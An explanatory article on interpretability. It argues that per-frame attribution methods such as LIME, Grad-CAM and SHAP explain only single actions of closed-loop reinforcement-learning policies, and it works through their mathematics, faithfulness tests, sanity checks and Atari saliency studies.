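# Why per-frame explanation methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM fall short for closed-loop reinforcement-learning policies

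## What a closed-loop policy is and what one might want explained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a road, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in the long run. Training yields a policy, which is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can read the reasons for an action off a network's weights. Researchers have therefore borrowed explanation methods from image classification, including LIME and Grad-CAM, which take one input and one output of a model and score the parts of the input by their contribution to the output. These scores are called an attribution, and a heat map of them over an image is called a saliency map. Applied to a policy, these methods give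 a per-frame explanation, which explains one action using only the policy and one input, without running the environment.

In a closed loop, however, the agent's actions affect what it observes next. The result people care about, such as a car staying on the road for a mile, depends on the whole sequence of observations and actions.

### A car that holds its lane

Lane following is a simple task that contains every part of the problem. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, with a safety driver to take over when it strayed.

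The state is everything about the situation at one instant that affects what happens next: the car's position across the lane, its heading and speed, the bend ahead, the grip of the tyres. The agent receives an observation rather than the state itself. For this car, the observation was one image from a forward-facing camera, together with the measured speed and steering angle. (The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that lane-keeping studies use either the car's true lateral position and angle or a camera image.) From the observation, the policy computes an action, here a steering value between −1 and 1 and a target speed. Each action moves the car and so changes the state that produces the next observation. This arrangement is called a closed loop.

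Each step also brings a reward, rₜ. Most lane-keeping studies base it on the distance from the centre line. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed instead, and ended the run, or episode, when the safety driver had to take control. Under their choice a car that is drifting towards the verge earns exactly as much at that instant as a car in the middle of the lane at the same speed. The difference appears only in the return, the sum of rewards from some step onwards:

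Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Kendall and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Two functions describe the expected return. The value function Vπ(s) is the average return from state s if policy π drives from there on. With speed as the reward, it is roughly the distance the car will cover before the safety driver steps in, with the nearest metres weighted most. The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the average return if the car first takes action a in state s and π drives afterwards. Suppose the car is drifting to the right. Steering gently left and going straight on earn the same reward at this step, but steering left has the higher Q-value. The size of the difference depends on the policy, because one step straight on lowers the return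 only slightly if π recovers well from the edge of the lane, but may end the episode if it recovers badly. A Q-value therefore depends on both the action and everything the same policy will do later. The learning algorithm in this experiment trained an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates Q-values. The two networks share some layers, and only the actor is needed to drive.

A run of the policy leaves behind a trajectory, or rollout: the sequence of states, observations, actions and rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product. If one leaves out the rewards, and supposes that each observation reveals the whole state, it reads:

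p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

The π factors come from the policy, and the p factors come from the environment (the road, tyres and traffic). A per-frame explanation concerns a single π factor.

### Agents that see more than one frame

An observation often doesn't reveal the whole state. A still picture shows where the car is in its lane but not how fast it is sliding sideways. The problem is worse indoors because, as Murphy points out, an image of a door may match many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. This is called partial observability, and designers have two common remedies for it.

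One remedy is to stack frames, giving the policy the last few observations at once. Two successive images of the lane are enough to show a drift. Stacking is simple, but it loses anything that happened before the oldest frame. The other remedy is a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory with each new observation, so that the memory can in principle summarise the entire past. Kendall and colleagues used neither, judging that one image, with speed and steering angle added, approximated the state well enough for lane following.

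This matters for explanation because what counts as "one input" depends on the policy. For a policy with stacked frames, it is the whole stack, so an attribution has to divide its scores among several moments. For a recurrent policy, the input also includes the memory. The car may steer left partly because of a road sign it passed some seconds ago, and a heat map over the current image cannot show that influence.

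### Inputs that depend on outputs

A classifier that labels photographs of road signs has no influence on which photograph it receives next, even when it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Most of statistical learning assumes this kind of setting, in which inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes what happens when a policy is trained as though its inputs were independent. The paper concerns imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from rewards, but the same dependence arises for any policy that acts on its own observations. If the program chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, one would expect Tε mistakes over T steps with independent inputs. In a closed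 loop, the expected number can reach the order of T²ε, because a single mistake may carry the agent into situations that the expert never visited and for which the program has no training. At an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, the two formulas give 0.1 and 10. The larger figure is a worst case, though Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the number of mistakes does grow that fast.

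They also observed the effect in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where a simple controller steered using the game's images. A controller trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off the track. More laps did not help, because they were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues then let the controller drive, collected the expert's steering for the situations it reached, and retrained it with this data added. After 15 rounds of this, it no longer fell off the track.

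The expert's laps and the controller's differed in the policy's state distribution, which is how often each state occurs when that policy is acting. Ross and colleagues write it dπ and define it as the probability of being in each state, averaged over the T steps of a run. In a complex environment, researchers cannot calculate dπ and can only sample it by running the policy.

A classifier's test photographs do not depend on the classifier, but the frames on which one might explain a policy come from running it. If part of the camera image is hidden while a policy drives a car, within a few steps the car is somewhere else and its camera records frames that it would not otherwise have recorded. The choice of frames matters even when nothing is hidden. A competent lane-keeping policy spends nearly all its time near the centre of the lane, so its typical frames contain little information about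 which inputs it relies on at the edge, where a wrong action does the most harm.

A system can act for reward without its actions affecting its later inputs. Murphy describes an intermediate case, the contextual bandit, with the example of a system that picks an advertisement for each web page. The choice affects whether the ad gets a click but, in this model, not which page comes next. Explaining such a system one decision at a time therefore misses no effects on later inputs.

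### What a user may ask

A person who sees the lane-keeping car swing left, run on for a while and end up on the verge may want to know several things:

- *Why this action now?* Why did the car steer left at that instant? The answer lies in the policy and its current input, including any memory.
- *Why this result?* Why did the car leave the road? This depends on every action in the run and on how the road and the car responded to each.
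- *What does the agent expect?* What future did its estimates attach to steering left? In the car of Kendall and colleagues, the critic supplies one such prediction, compressed into a single number.
- *Which moment decided the episode?* The frame in which the wheels cross the line may come long after the last step at which a different action would have saved the run.

A per-frame explanation addresses only why the agent took this action now, and only part of that question. It addresses which parts of the input affected the output, but not what the action was for. If a heat map highlights the right-hand lane marking as the car steers left, the car may be correcting a drift or moving over ahead of a bend, and the map could look the same in both cases. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues for the AAAI conference of 2026, makes this point in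 general terms. It says that feature attribution on a policy network may reveal what influenced the choice of an action, but does not clarify how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. The overview argues from the structure of the problem and reports no experiment. The argument is sound as far as it goes, because the long-term objective enters only through later states, which a per-frame method never computes. Applying the same method to the critic's output shows which pixels raise the predicted return, but not which future events would produce that return.

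Surveys divide the questions along similar lines. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain one action in one situation, one particular sequence of interactions, or the policy as a whole. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) distinguishes single actions, trajectories and skills, where a skill is a longer stretch of behaviour that the agent can call on as a unit. Baier and colleagues add the algorithm that makes the decisions and the environment as the agent models it, both of which lie outside the agent's behaviour.

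In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. Why-questions made up 9.8% of the total. Of these 190, 26 asked why the robot had failed at something and another 23 asked about the order of its actions, and a single frame is not enough to answer either kind. Many of the rest were about tasks such as putting eggs in the fridge, which take a robot a long series of movements. On a five-point scale of importance, why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest score of twelve categories. Questions about potential problems scored highest, at 4.01, such as what the robot would do if it dropped a piece of clothing, or how it notices its own mistakes. These questions are about the closed loop, because the answers depend on how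 the robot would act in a state that has not yet occurred.

The difference in importance is less than half a point, and the participants were onlookers who saw each task once, so this is weak evidence that people care little why a robot acts. Someone investigating an accident might rank the questions differently. Still, a method that explains single actions does not answer most of the questions in this collection.

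Researchers disagree about what this means for per-frame methods. Defenders argue that because a policy computes each action from its current input, an attribution over that input properly explains the action and is a practical way to find faults. Critics of saliency maps reply that a map only suggests a hypothesis about the agent, which researchers must then test by experiment. A broader objection is that studying the policy apart from its environment cannot explain what the closed loop does. Some researchers would explain the actual consequences of an agent's choices, or those the agent predicts, instead of the choices themselves. Others would look for the few moments that decided how an episode ended.

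## How LIME, Grad-CAM and Shapley values explain a single classification

The per-frame methods are easiest to understand when applied to an image classifier, a function f that takes an image x and returns a score for each class, such as "stop sign". LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) hide parts of the image and record how the score for one class changes. Grad-CAM instead uses values from inside the network.

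### LIME: a simple model fitted around one image

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works with any classifier, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly around one input. For an image, their procedure has five steps:

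1. Split the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list of ones and zeros then describes any altered version of the image, with 1 for a patch left as it is and 0 for a patch turned grey.
2. Switch patches off at random to make many altered images.
3. Run the classifier on each altered image and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Give each altered image a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where σ sets how fast the weight falls.
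5. Select the K most useful patches with Lasso, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful inputs to zero, and fit a linear model to those patches by weighted least squares.

Hiding part of an input in this way is known as masking, and a simple model fitted to imitate another is a surrogate. In symbols, LIME's explanation of x is the surrogate g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

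Here z is an altered image, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and the sum runs over all samples. L measures how poorly the surrogate approximates the classifier near x. Ω penalises complexity, and for linear models it is infinite if more than K patches have a non-zero weight.

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a photograph shows a stop sign, and the photograph is divided into three patches: the face of the sign, its pole and some trees. Each patch is either kept or turned grey, so there are only eight versions of the image, and LIME can use all of them instead of sampling. Suppose also that a version's weight halves with each patch turned grey.

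| Patches left visible | Classifier's probability | Weight | Surrogate's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, pole, trees | 0.9 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Face, pole | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Face, trees | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Face | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Pole, trees | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Pole | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Trees | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.125 | −0.03 |

The best linear fit is g = −0.03 + 0.7 · face + 0.2 · pole + 0 · trees. A heat map of these weights would colour the face of the sign strongly, the pole faintly and the trees not at all. The fit is approximate because the pole raises this classifier's output only when the face is visible, and a sum of separate contributions cannot represent that dependence.

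Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the samples and showing the result to the user. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measures this fit for each image, because a LIME map is meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the network. Patches can also be the wrong unit of explanation. For example, switching patches on and off will not reveal why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

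Random sampling adds another source of error, since two runs on the same image can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to this uncertainty, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) measured how much the rankings vary. LIME ran ten times on each of 100 images, with the same patches but new random samples. Agreement among the rankings of the ten most important patches averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high, but the rankings still varied between runs.

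Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten known words per document, and it recovered over 90% of those words. They also trained a deliberately bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, though some of it may come from a second look at the same images. LIME is good at exposing this kind of fault, where a classifier relies on something that occupies its own part of the picture.

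### Grad-CAM: weighted feature maps

LIME is slow because every explanation takes many runs of the classifier. In 2016, it took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image network. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, but it works only on networks with convolutional layers.

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the maps of the last convolutional layer, reasoning that they capture meaningful features, such as parts of objects, and still preserve their locations. The rest of the network turns the maps into class scores.

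The method first computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map, which is the rate at which the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the Z cells of each map Aᵏ to get a single weight for the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

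heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

If two feature maps of four cells each, [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [1, 0]], have weights 0.5 and −0.2, their weighted sum is [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1]]. Setting negative values to zero gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], so the top-left and bottom-right of the image count in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs because the method enlarges a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the VGG network they studied, to the size of the image.

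Like LIME, Grad-CAM has exposed shortcuts in classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on image-search pictures in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM's heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

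Averaging the gradients can, however, make the heat map highest where small changes to the feature maps don't affect the class score. Suppose the weights in the example above, 0.5 and −0.2, are the averages of the gradients [[1, 1], [0, 0]] and [[−0.4, −0.4], [0, 0]]. Small changes in the bottom row of either map then have no effect on the class score, yet the highest value in the heat map is in the bottom row.

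This also happens in trained networks. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, permanently cut the connections from the lower part of a VGG-like network's last feature maps before training it, so the bottom 24% of each image could not affect the output. The network still classified images reasonably well, with the right class among its top five guesses 87% of the time. Grad-CAM nevertheless highlighted objects in the disconnected strip. Most methods derived from Grad-CAM also use one weight for a whole feature map and share the problem.

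### Shapley values and SHAP

In the stop-sign example, it is unclear how to divide the credit between the face and the pole, because the pole adds 0.3 to the probability when the face is visible and nothing otherwise. Game theory has a standard solution. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a payoff among players who produce it together.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A vote needs a simple majority. The parties join a coalition one at a time, and a party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over all possible orders. Any two parties have a majority, so the second to join always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party is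 second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

In general, let F be the set of players and v(S) the payoff that a subset S would obtain on its own. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

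Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four conditions. The values add up to the total payoff minus the payoff of the empty coalition. Two players who always add the same amount receive the same value. A player who never adds anything receives zero. If two games are combined in a weighted sum, each player's value in the combined game is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two games.

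SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies the formula to a model's prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a version in which the players are the input features and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. In the stop sign example, a grey patch replaces each unknown feature. The face adds 0.5 if it comes before the pole and 0.8 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the face's Shapley value is 0.65. The pole adds 0.3 if it comes after the face and nothing if it comes before, so its value is 0.15. The trees get 0. Together with the 0.1 that the classifier returns for a fully grey image, these values add up to exactly 0.9, the probability being explained, whereas LIME's weights add up to 0.87.

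Lundberg and Lee showed that the two methods are closely related. If LIME drops its complexity penalty and uses a particular weighting in place of its distance-based one, its regression returns the Shapley values. With M patches, of which m are visible, the required weight is

(M − 1) / [C(M, m) · m · (M − m)]

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m patches out of M. The weight is infinite when all or none of the patches are visible, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly in those two cases. In the stop-sign example, the other six versions all get the same weight, 1/3, and the fit gives 0.65, 0.15 and 0. LIME's own weighting is a rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee proved that methods of this type not based on Shapley values must break at least one of two reasonable requirements. One is that the contributions add up to the output. The other is that a feature's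 credit never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or makes it larger. Exact Shapley values need every subset of features, which for 50 patches means about 10¹⁵ versions of the image, so in practice SHAP also relies on sampling.

It is harder to determine what the model would return with some features unknown, since a classifier needs a complete input. Beechey and colleagues describe two common ways to fill the gap. One draws the unknown features from values that usually accompany the known ones. This keeps inputs realistic, but a feature the model never uses can get credit just because it is correlated with one it does use. The other draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Unused features always get zero credit, but the calculation includes impossible combinations, such as a one-room house with five bathrooms. Researchers disagree about which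 is better, and the two can give different explanations of the same prediction.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. A heat map can look right without being faithful. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input. Selvaraju and colleagues masked one patch of an image at a time and compared the drop in the score with Grad-CAM's values. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, higher than for the three existing methods they compared with Grad-CAM but well below 1, which would mean perfect agreement.

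*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests that are now widely used. The deletion test removes pixels from the image in the map's order of importance, most important first, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. In the stop-sign example, deleting the face, then the pole, then the trees gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and an area of 0.23. The reverse order gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and an area of 0.67. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

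These tests do not use human judgements of where the evidence should be. Petsiuk and colleagues argued that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, so comparing its map with a box drawn around the car would wrongly penalise the map for highlighting the road. The same caution applies to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which scores Grad-CAM, a variant of SHAP and other methods by how well their maps match regions marked in advance.

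On ResNet50, a standard image network, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 on deletion and 0.677 on insertion, and LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694. Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, which averages thousands of random masks weighted by the classifier's output, did a little better, at 0.108 and 0.727. Such scores are easier to interpret alongside a random baseline, which *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) includes for a network that classifies hand signs. Grad-CAM scored 0.081 on deletion, against 0.211 for removing pixels at random, and 0.888 on insertion, against 0.605. A variant called Grad-CAM++ produced neater maps, closely confined to the fingers, but did worse than Grad-CAM on both tests because the network used the whole hand.

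Grad-CAM can therefore find regions that matter to a classifier, but a method's faithfulness also depends on the model and the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to tables of numbers instead of images, and measured faithfulness with a rank correlation on which random attributions would score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian housing data, but both scored around 0.3 on wine quality data. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heat maps on classifiers that detect AI-generated images. It attributes this to the evidence being a texture spread over the whole image, not an object in one place.

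A weakness of these tests is that their results depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that restoring an oval region on a plain background could make a classifier report a balloon. They chose a blurred background for insertion and a constant colour for deletion. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with different replacements, including noise, black, the average colour and shuffled pixels, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They also proved that this can happen in a purely linear model, where one group of methods is optimal if zeros replace the deleted features and another is optimal if random noise does.

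Insertion gave more stable rankings, but this was because about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the network's training images. Maps therefore scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. None of the usual replacements for a region both removed its information and kept the image realistic. Deletion and insertion scores can distinguish a useful map from a random one, but small differences between methods, like those in the ResNet50 comparison, are weak evidence that one is better.

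### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the more basic requirement that an explanation of a trained network should change if what the network has learned is destroyed. In their first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In their second, they compared the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising them.

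Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed the first test because its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's to add fine detail, also failed that test. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, had mixed results. Their positive and negative scores became scrambled, but the outline of a bird in the original photograph was still visible after much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that some of these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the network recognised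 the bird.

Grad-CAM passed, but on one of the four similarity measures, which compares the visual structure of two maps, its maps for Inception stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of the weight test depend on the images used. On specially designed tasks where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too.

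More recent results for Grad-CAM agree with the original ones. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomising only the network's final layer reduced the rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39, and randomising earlier layers as well reduced it to below 0.2. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, did worse: its maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals after the last two blocks were randomised, so much of what they showed came from the image rather than from what the network had learned.

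*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such checks are necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM passes them, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that it still highlights parts of an image that cannot affect the output. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives another example, a classifier that had learned to rely on a marker planted in the images and was right on 98% of marked test images but only 63% of clean ones. On marked images, the Grad-CAM map always peaked on the marker. On clean images, it still peaked on the same spot, now empty, 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. The textbook counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, because the classifier depends on that spot whether or not the marker is there. But someone who did not already know about the marker would be unlikely to work that out from a map that highlights an empty corner.

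### What the methods assume

LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP each explain a model's output for one fixed input. LIME may run a road-sign classifier thousands of times, but always on altered copies of the same photograph.

These methods also explain one number at a time. For a classifier, the natural choice is the score of one class. A policy may output a steering angle and a speed together, so someone has to choose which to explain. Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, and Selvaraju and colleagues named reinforcement learning as an area for future work. Other researchers have since made saliency maps for game-playing agents.

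LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP explain a classifier's output without accounting for what happens afterwards. LIME fits a surrogate to the output, Grad-CAM starts from the gradient of a score, and SHAP uses a prediction as the payoff to divide. This suits a classifier whose task ends with the label. The Shapley formula can be applied to other payoffs, and Beechey and colleagues also use it to divide up an agent's expected return.

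LIME and SHAP assume that the model's output for a masked input is informative, even though the training data may have contained nothing like a photograph with grey patches. A drop in the score may come from the missing information or from the unfamiliar look of the image, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Grad-CAM does not mask the input, but researchers evaluate it with deletion and insertion tests, which mask parts of the image.

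## The case for explaining a policy frame by frame

Defenders of per-frame methods argue that a policy computes each action from its current input, and they also have a practical argument. A high score or a video of the agent playing shows that a policy works in the situations it has met, but not which parts of the screen it depends on. One agent may rely on the ball and another on an incidental feature of the display, and nobody may notice the difference until that feature disappears. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) therefore call for debugging tools that reveal when an agent makes the right decision for the wrong reason, before anyone puts it in a machine that could hurt people.

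### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, gave this argument much of its experimental support. They trained agents to play old Atari video games from the screen image. Each agent was a recurrent network with two outputs, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the value of the situation. To measure how much a region of the current frame I matters, they blurred it slightly:

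Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, and M is a mask that is highest at pixel (i, j) and fades to zero around it. The result is the original frame with one blurred spot. Blurring the ball in Pong mainly makes its position less certain, whereas a grey patch, as in LIME, would add new edges and colours.

They then compared the network's outputs for the two frames. The actor's and the critic's saliency scores for the spot are

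S_π = ½ ‖π_u − π_u′‖² and S_V = ½ (V − V′)²

Here π_u is the logits, the raw scores that the network's final softmax step converts into a probability for each action. V is the critic's estimate, and the primes mark outputs for the blurred frame. Suppose the logits for up, stay and down are 2, 0.5 and −1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 0.7 and −0.4. The ball's score is then ½(0.8² + 0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.52. Repeating this at every fifth pixel across and down gives a heat map. The score does not show whether the blur made the chosen action more or less likely. It can even be high when the probabilities stay the same, because adding an equal amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

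Greydanus and colleagues had a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. It highlighted the ball only after the winning shot. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent by learning a precise series of moves that exploits a fully predictable game.

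The map alone does not establish that conclusion, because the blur affects only the current frame and the agent's memory comes from earlier, sharp frames. An agent that had worked out the ball's path a moment before could produce the same map as one that ignored the ball. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested the conclusion directly. Later researchers tested similar interpretations by changing the game and found that some were wrong.

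### Agents with a planted cue

A second experiment is stronger evidence, because Greydanus and colleagues knew beforehand what the maps ought to highlight. They trained agents to copy a strong "expert" agent's moves in each of three games. They added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, whose brightness encoded the expert's most probable action. Some agents got correct hints, so they could copy the expert without using the rest of the screen. The control agents got random hints. After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps clearly differed in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out for the agents that had correct hints.

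This experiment shows that a saliency map can detect reliance on a cue in the frames examined. The conditions were favourable because the cue had its own place on the screen and appeared in every frame, and the researchers knew about it. The maps did not measure how much the cue contributed to the score over a whole game, which would have required running the agents without the cue.

Greydanus and colleagues then surveyed 31 students, who watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Asked which agent had the more robust strategy, they answered as follows:

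| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% also identified the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information, the same percentage that had named the ball without them. The rise from 35.5% to 58.1% is seven people, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may account for some of it. However, participants generally wrote that they changed their minds because the first agent looked mainly at "the green dots", which suggests that the maps caused much of the change. A quarter of the students still preferred the hint-reading agent.

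### Weak agents and memory

The same maps helped researchers find faults in agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps for several partly trained agents highlighted the maze's corridors but not the ghosts, which a player must avoid. This led Greydanus and colleagues to look at the rewards, where they noticed that an agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They could check this fact about the training set-up without relying on the maps.

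Greydanus and colleagues also tried to measure the role of memory. Instead of blurring pixels, they reduced the values in the network's memory by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, while the result for Space Invaders was less clear. They called these results preliminary and noted a simpler explanation, that the policy may be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the effects of the memory change and other disturbances at the same step.

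### Gradients and objects

Earlier saliency maps of game-playing agents mostly used the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its input pixels. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018), for example, takes the absolute values of these derivatives for both the policy and the value estimate of an agent in a shooting game, and its maps highlight the area around a monster. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used saliency maps to compare the part of a network that estimates a state's value with the part that estimates each action's advantage, or how much better that action is than the policy's average. *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021) reports that in the racing game Enduro, the value part responds to the road, and the advantage part responds strongly when a crash is imminent.

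Computing a Jacobian takes far fewer runs of the network than blurring does. Greydanus and colleagues objected that it measures sensitivity to tiny pixel changes that may have no physical meaning, and that its maps are hard to read. Rosynski and colleagues also found plain gradient maps too noisy for debugging, but had more success with Guided Backpropagation. An agent they were developing, with separate value and advantage parts, scored over 3,000 in the submarine game Seaquest despite two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the two parts merged. A similar network without the errors scored about the same, so the score alone would not have revealed them. The team found them because the maps for the value part were strong and chaotic, while those for the advantage part looked normal.

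Rosynski and colleagues took such results as evidence against Adebayo and colleagues' finding that Guided Backpropagation behaves much like an edge detector. The maps for two parts of a network differed on the same frame, so they depended on the network and not only on the edges in the frame. But Rosynski and colleagues did not repeat the test with random weights, so their results do not show that an object's outline in such a map reflects something the agent has learned.

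A Jacobian map scores pixels, whereas people tend to think in terms of objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, used image recognition to find the objects on the screen, covered each in turn with the background colour, and computed

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s_o is the screen without object o. A positive w means that the object raises the return predicted for the action, and a negative w means that it lowers it. In Ms. Pac-Man, one would expect positive scores for food and negative ones for a nearby ghost.

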